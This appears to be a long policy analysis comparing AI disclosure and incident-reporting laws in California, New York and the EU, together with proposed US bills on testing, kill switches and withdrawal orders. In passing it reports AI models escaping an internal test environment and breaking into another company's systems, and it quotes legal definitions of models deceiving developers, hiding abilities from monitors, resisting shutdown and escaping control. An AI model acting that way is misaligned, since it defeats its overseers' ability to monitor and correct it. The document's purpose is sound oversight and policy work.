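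Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Such incidents are a stronger reason to limit what evaluators take away from a developer's offices than to limit what they publish, because redacting the final report does not protect the notes it was based on.

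Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, Anthropic decides what to remove, and METR can only tell readers that something was removed. An independent reviewer, accepted by both sides and bound to secrecy, could settle disagreements instead. Anthropic would mark each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason, and the reviewer would read the passage and decide whether the reason was good enough. US judges do something similar when they privately inspect records that a government agency wants to withhold.

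A reviewer could also suggest a compromise, such as replacing an exact figure with a range. In the August report, "roughly two" would have revealed almost nothing to competitors while giving readers a fairer picture than "not yet by a factor of 2".

This would make it much harder for a company to hide bad news by claiming it was confidential, and would add only one or two people to those who know the secret. It would help outside scientists less. If the reviewer agreed that most of Anthropic's redactions were justified, the public would have more reason to trust them but still couldn't examine the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could interpret the evidence independently. Redactions could also expire, since details of how a company trained its models in 2025 may be worth little to competitors a few years later.

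The reviewer would need to understand frontier AI research without working for a competitor or hoping for a job at the developer, and few people qualify. The developer would also have to accept decisions it disliked. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The access Anthropic gave METR went well beyond such an audit, but it depends on the company's promise. If a reviewer restored a passage that Anthropic considered vital to keep out, the company could comply and then offer less access next time.

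## Disclosure duties in California, New York and the European Union

METR could work inside Anthropic only because the company agreed, but the law now requires some disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The American laws rely mainly on publication, while the EU relies mainly on reports to a regulator.

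### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a start-up that trained such a model but earned less than $500 million would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but would not have to publish a safety framework. The law sets no fine for a start-up that ignores its duties.

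Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
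- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item is narrower than the concern that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. If a criminal uses a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack himself, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because a human is overseeing it. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while publishing little about the most common way a hacking model might cause harm.

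The definition is strict about information that is already available. It excludes what people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook, but a model's advice on weapons can still count even if a competitor's model gives the same advice. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, lowers the rating when weaker models can do the same thing.

### The framework and the release report

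A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

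The state does not set the thresholds or judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so a company that sets a high threshold and discloses it has complied. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

The law also requires a report at release. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, every frontier developer must publish:

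- its website and a way to contact it
- the release date, supported languages and types of output
- the model's intended uses
- any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. Since the law requires only summaries, a few pages could probably satisfy it, far fewer than Anthropic published about Mythos Preview.

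Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would probably qualify for this exception because it matched the company's central estimate, so the rule is less effective against selective wording than against lies.

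### Confidential reports and incidents

California also collects information that the public does not see. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information.

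Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
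- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

These definitions leave large gaps. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful. If nobody was injured in the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it would be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute both conditions well past the 15-day reporting deadline.

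### Redactions, whistleblowers and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer may remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. As in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, readers learn that something is missing, but here the developer writes the notice itself and nobody outside the company has to check that a redaction was necessary.

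An employee who knows what the company removed could tell the authorities. SB 53, the frontier AI law that might apply to OpenAI's dismissed researchers, protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" when they report to officials or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the disclosure law. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors each quarter.

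California's AI law strongly protects the whistleblowers it covers. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A programmer on a product team who notices that a safeguard doesn't work may have no duties connected with critical incidents, and so not qualify. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which may not help if the danger she found is legal.

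A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which probably deters most of these companies more than the fine does.

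### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early but may act too late to prevent harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving officials ways to verify it.

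Singer and colleagues point out that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. They treat basic questions about the law as open, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

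Some of the report's contributors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so they know the subject well, but some of them have a stake in it.

It is too early to judge the law's confidential reporting, because the state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Outsiders can already read the frameworks and release reports but have no official count of incidents to compare them with.

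### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed a stricter law in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the amendment adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

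The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of SB 53's definitions, including those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Its rules on frameworks, release reports and redactions are also nearly the same. These are the main differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
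| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can officials add duties without a new statute? | Not to the main disclosure duties | Yes, including further reports or publications |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement naming their major owners, renew it every two years and pay the office's costs |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |
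| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The New York office's power to make rules may matter most. If the theft of model weights became common, the office could consider requiring reports of thefts that had injured nobody, while California would probably have to pass another law. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. A regulator could use the phrase "in detail" to demand more than vague promises.

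From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The office does not examine the model before accepting the statement, and the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, so this is at most a weak form of licensing.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than the state laws do. Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it built and tested the model, and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. If Larkfield, the invented medical-software company, sold its triage tool in Germany, it could ask for the model's technical requirements and usage policy, but it would have no right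 to the results of the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU also covers more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

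The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. If they have good reason for a delay, they can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The report describes the model's abilities, expected uses and intended behavior. It also explains the risk assessment, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

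The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. The Act itself requires every developer to publish only one document, a summary of the model's training data, although it exempts no one from publishing more.

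The Code's incident deadlines depend on the harm, and they fill some of the gaps in the American definitions.

| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A developer loses control of a model and someone dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A model helps cause a serious, irreversible disruption of a power grid | Only if it meets the definition of an incident | Only if it meets the definition of an incident | 2 days |

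The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, whatever their job.

### Enforcement in Europe

For a year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk systems, but not these duties.

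The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss problems with a developer. If these fail, the AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself. Lawfare notes that an evaluation can extend to the source code. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

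In serious cases the Commission can also request that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power is the closest European equivalent to the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June. It was written for AI models, whereas Lutnick relied on export rules that may not cover access to a hosted model. A developer could also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. The European procedure is fairer to developers, but because it begins with dialogue, it might be too slow if attackers were already using a model.

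### Why "intended purpose" suits some products better

The AI Act began as a product-safety law, and many of its rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use and context its provider intends. This works well for Larkfield's triage tool. Because the tool is meant to rank hospital patients by urgency, an inspector can check how often it ranks them wrongly and whether doctors can overrule it. Using it to choose which hospital staff to dismiss would clearly be outside that purpose.

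Fable 5.2 has no comparable purpose. Anthropic could list writing, programming and research as intended uses, but that list would cover nearly everything users do with the model and reveal almost nothing about the risk. Because many of the model's abilities are dual use, the list also wouldn't show which harmful uses are possible. The EU therefore asks providers of general-purpose models for the intended tasks and the usage policy, but bases its strictest rules on the model's capabilities.

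SB 53 requires developers to state "intended uses" without defining the term. It also requires them to publish "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which are more informative because a customer can compare them with what she wants to do. Anthropic's special terms for the Pentagon, which allowed offensive cyber operations, applied to one customer, so a release report could probably omit them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The public could therefore learn from these reports what a developer forbids ordinary customers to do without learning what it allows the military to do.

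### A model given to 50 partners

Suppose a large developer finishes a model in February 2027 and discovers that it can break into company networks. The developer keeps the model from the public but gives it to 50 partners, including a bank in New York and a telecommunications company in Germany, which use it to find flaws in their own software. The model exceeds all the computing thresholds, and the developer has signed the EU's Code.

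| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report when partners get the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because one partner is in the EU |
| Who receives that report? | The public | The public | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| What if partners only evaluate the model? | No release report | No release report | Probably no Model Report yet |
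| What if only the developer's staff use it? | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries | Usually no Model Report |

In both states, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, regardless of how many partners get access or whether the public does. SB 53 therefore probably required Anthropic to publish a release report for Mythos Preview in April 2026, if the company had used enough computing power to train it. Much of the detail in Anthropic's system card was voluntary.

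The states make an exception if the partners' primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners who search their own code are mainly there to fix their software, so it would be unconvincing for a developer to call them evaluators to avoid a report, even though they will also notice the model's strengths and weaknesses.

In the EU, the developer's duty depends on where its partners are. The AI Act applies when a developer supplies a model for use in the EU as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. If the developer dropped the German company and had no other partner in the EU, it would normally not have to send the AI Office a Model Report. European officials could then know least about the models that developers withhold from European defenders, though they could still read the report published in California.

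If only staff use a model, the public may not learn that it exists. In California and New York, the developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, and the state gets the periodic summaries. A company could still use a dangerous model for almost three months before the next summary is due. The EU generally doesn't count a model as on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Signatories have agreed to assess risks during development, but the Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. The limited disclosure of internal use is a serious weakness in all three systems, because the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July were in internal testing.

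### How much the frameworks promise

SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in their frameworks, so its value depends on what they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

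Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting what others already did.

Commitments to share information with outsiders are part of the score for risk governance, which also covers decision-making, audits and board oversight.

| Area | Median score | Best practice found in any framework, combined |
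|---|---|---|
| Risk governance, including transparency | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap was widest in governance, which suggests that a lack of known methods did not hold companies back. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and did not make clear who could veto a release.

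The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it or does more than it promised. Scoring also requires judgement, and a standard taken from nuclear power may be too demanding for a young industry. Some frameworks have probably changed since they were scored, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its own. But vague wording matters more now that breaking a framework can lead to a fine. SB 53 therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing", which is almost impossible to break.

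The law partly counteracts this by making companies publicly justify material changes. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation, which would now be harder to do unnoticed. A large developer must also publish a summary of its test results in its release report, even if it never promised to in its framework.

### The main criticisms

Critics who want stronger laws complain that developers write most of the disclosures about themselves. Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that internal risk reports consistently understate threats and that California should force companies to accept more outside evaluators. SB 53 has developers report how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. CSIS notes that California legislators added such a requirement in July 2025 and removed it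 before the final vote, and that New York also dropped one. Illinois kept its annual outside audit requirement.

California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither closes this gap. SB 813 creates auditors with state credentials, but companies can choose whether to hire them. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended compulsory independent testing, broader incident reporting and standards set by the state. These recommendations are not law, but they amount to an admission that SB 53 requires too little verification.

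Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was meant as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public ones that officials can monitor and enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument was good in 2025, when legislators knew little about what these models would do, but is weaker after a year of documented incidents. Still, a detailed safety standard written in 2025 would probably have missed much of what happened in 2026.

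Others think the laws already require too much. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance costs. The right to redact largely addresses the first concern. As for cost, the largest developers published frameworks and system cards before the law required them, and SB 53 accepts those documents. The burden would grow if many states wrote different rules, which is one reason the Trump administration wants a federal law to override them. It would also be greater in Europe, where the duties are more extensive. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) reports that companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all. Regulation may be part of the reason, but the UK had no equivalent of the AI Act.

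Disclosure also doesn't stop a dangerous release. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law contains no duty to avoid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer could publish an honest report that its model might help someone build a biological weapon and then sell the model, and if the developer's framework allowed the release, California would have no power under SB 53 to prevent it.

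## Proposed laws on restricting a model's release

Several federal proposals would let the government test a model before release, order its withdrawal or outlaw a whole class of systems. None had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so most sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Reports and outside tests

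The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), they drew it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

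The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and places more duties on developers as they grow.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report at release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire a yearly auditor |
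| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced the catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is harder, because it could mean weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, and there is no agreed way to measure either. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophe must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

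The bill would close two gaps in the state laws. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. They would also have to send the Commerce Department the full version of anything they publish with redactions, so an official could check whether the redactions were justified.

However, if a developer gave partners a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, the bill would let it postpone its public report until a wider release, as long as it sent the report to the department. Under that rule, Anthropic might have given Mythos Preview to its partners without telling the public. California law would probably have required a public report, but the bill would override state rules on these subjects.

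### A wait before release or further use

In July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would make government testing compulsory. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

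The NSA could not then block the release. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the agency would only "share relevant guidance", which the developer could ignore. If testers found on the twentieth day that a model could shut down a power grid, they would have to persuade the company not to release it or find another legal power to stop it. Handing over the weights is also riskier than letting officials test a hosted model, because anyone who stole the NSA's copy could run it.

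On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill for mandatory safety reviews under a different name, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Earlier that month John Kennedy, a Republican, had failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by the same procedure (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Neither attempt shows how a majority would have voted.

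Dario Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would limit the company's internal use of the model and need not delay customers' access. Amodei also wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

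### Orders to withdraw a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition resembles California's but also includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a model that helps a human attacker. The secretary could issue a provisional order, then a final one. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

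Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and it went to a House committee. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

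Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a covered incident occurs when a model does one of these things:

- resists a lawful instruction to shut down
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor
- escapes its developer's or operator's control
- behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage

The second item sets no minimum level of harm, so a trivial deception could qualify, although the department's response would have to be proportionate. The bill also excludes structured testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill did not apply. The government could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the models escaped.

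Senators also discussed a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, then published her own principles, which include federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

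### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that far exceeds human abilities and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

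A ban leaves officials less discretion over individual releases only if its definitions are clear. The Reason article objects that the precursor traits would cover systems already in use. But Sanders has a reason to set the line early, because a government might not be able to withdraw a superintelligent system once it existed. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

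### Limits on the power to restrict

Many critics of the current system accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, public and open to court review, and would also consider letting Congress overrule the president. It would apply these limits whichever law the government used and whether or not the model was open-weight.

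Other critics focus on the criteria. Dean Ball objected that the licensing was improvised, and the Foundation for American Innovation objected that nobody knew its standards. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators made a similar complaint about "opaque standards" in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

The two House bills meet these demands unevenly.

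| Limit | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Definition in the bill; the secretary need not publish testing methods | Definition in the bill; officials update who is covered each year |
| Deadline | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Written reasons | Yes, in less detail for a provisional order | Only in a report to Congress |
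| Court review | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Yes, if the developer files within 60 days |
| Congressional override | No, but Congress gets notice within three days | No, but Congress gets a report |

Congress could not override an order simply by voting against it, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law to cancel an executive decision. The president can veto that law, so lifting an order the president supported could take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could instead make every order expire after a set period, such as six months, unless Congress passed a law to extend the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary could renew a final order indefinitely by making a new finding each time.

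*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, because its verifiers and emergency orders cover a developer's internal use. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it would do little about how the Pentagon uses a model. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer their technology to others.

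### The June order under the two House bills

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June, Howard Lutnick could have ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, without relying on a ban on foreign nationals. He would first have had to give the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the flaw, or explain in writing why there was no time. His order would have had to describe the danger and what Anthropic could do to end the restriction. A demand to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, with no explanation of the threat, would not have met these requirements.

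Lutnick would also have needed to determine, at least provisionally, that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic would have pointed out that eight models on sale could write the same attack. Officials could have cited another clause, which excludes information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model. The bill therefore doesn't settle June's main disagreement, which was whether a model must add to the danger that other models already pose.

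The proposed law's time limits would have made little difference, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Lutnick could have taken 14 days to answer a request to lift the order, or 30 days to hold a hearing and decide. Anthropic could not have challenged a provisional order in court until a final order was issued, unless it claimed that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The same limit would have applied to Legion LegalTech's suit, which was filed after 11 days. The secretary would have had to publish his decision to lift the order, but not the provisional order itself.

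The FRONTIER Act's most important protection is that no official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the Act been in force, the June order would have been unenforceable if fear of a catastrophic cyberattack was a substantial reason for it, and Anthropic could have sued. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Officials could have called that a separate reason, and a court would have had to decide what motivated them.

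The Kill Switch Act would not have authorised the June order, because Amazon's researchers were running a test and Fable 5 did what they asked, so there was no covered incident. The bill might not even have applied to Fable 5, because it requires at least $500 million in revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the model was three days old. The bill would not have forbidden the order either, because the Commerce Department could still have used export controls. If Homeland Security had found grounds for its own order, the bill would have required Anthropic to notify users where practicable. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require such notice, though notice would help businesses such as Larkfield.

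### The case against approval regimes

In May, when the White House was reportedly considering an approval process for AI models similar to the one for new drugs, Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argued against it in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). Unlike a drug, which has fixed chemical properties, a language model responds to an almost unlimited range of requests. Lyons doubts that officials could certify a model as safe when its own developer can't eliminate its mistakes, and he thinks a certificate would give a false sense of security.

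This is a good argument against certificates, but a test can find a serious danger without proving that there are no others. Warner's July bill would require testing but not certification, and the emergency powers depend on evidence of danger.

Lyons prefers to rely on companies' own caution, reinforced by lawsuits when models cause harm. He cites Project Glasswing as proof that Anthropic needed no government order to restrict Mythos. Later events weaken this argument, since OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into another company's systems. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than a developer can pay.

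Approval takes time, which helps foreign rivals. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos Preview by about five months. Warner's 21 days would use up a small part of that lead, but a 90-day order would use up more than half. David Sacks's warning about the race with China therefore applies much more strongly to long suspensions than to short tests.

Compliance costs may also protect established companies. Lyons notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford a licensing process that a start-up might not, and that Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. OpenAI now supports independent audits too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves.

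The charge is plausible for costly duties that apply to everyone. It is less plausible for Amodei's proposed wait, because slowing the strongest models would give competitors time to catch up. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so a challenger would face them only after it had grown very large.

Political abuse is a more serious concern. An official who can stop a release can use that power to punish a critic, and Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. But officials took Fable 5 offline without a law written for the purpose. A statute that required written reasons and prompt court review would probably make abuse harder than it is now, though one without those requirements could make it easier.

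### Free speech and agency powers

The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In one exception, in 1979, a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

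An evaluator would have strong protection for publishing a finding that a model could help make a biological weapon, but weaker protection if the report included usable instructions. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply to developing, deploying and using models, so they would not normally stop anyone from publishing a finding.

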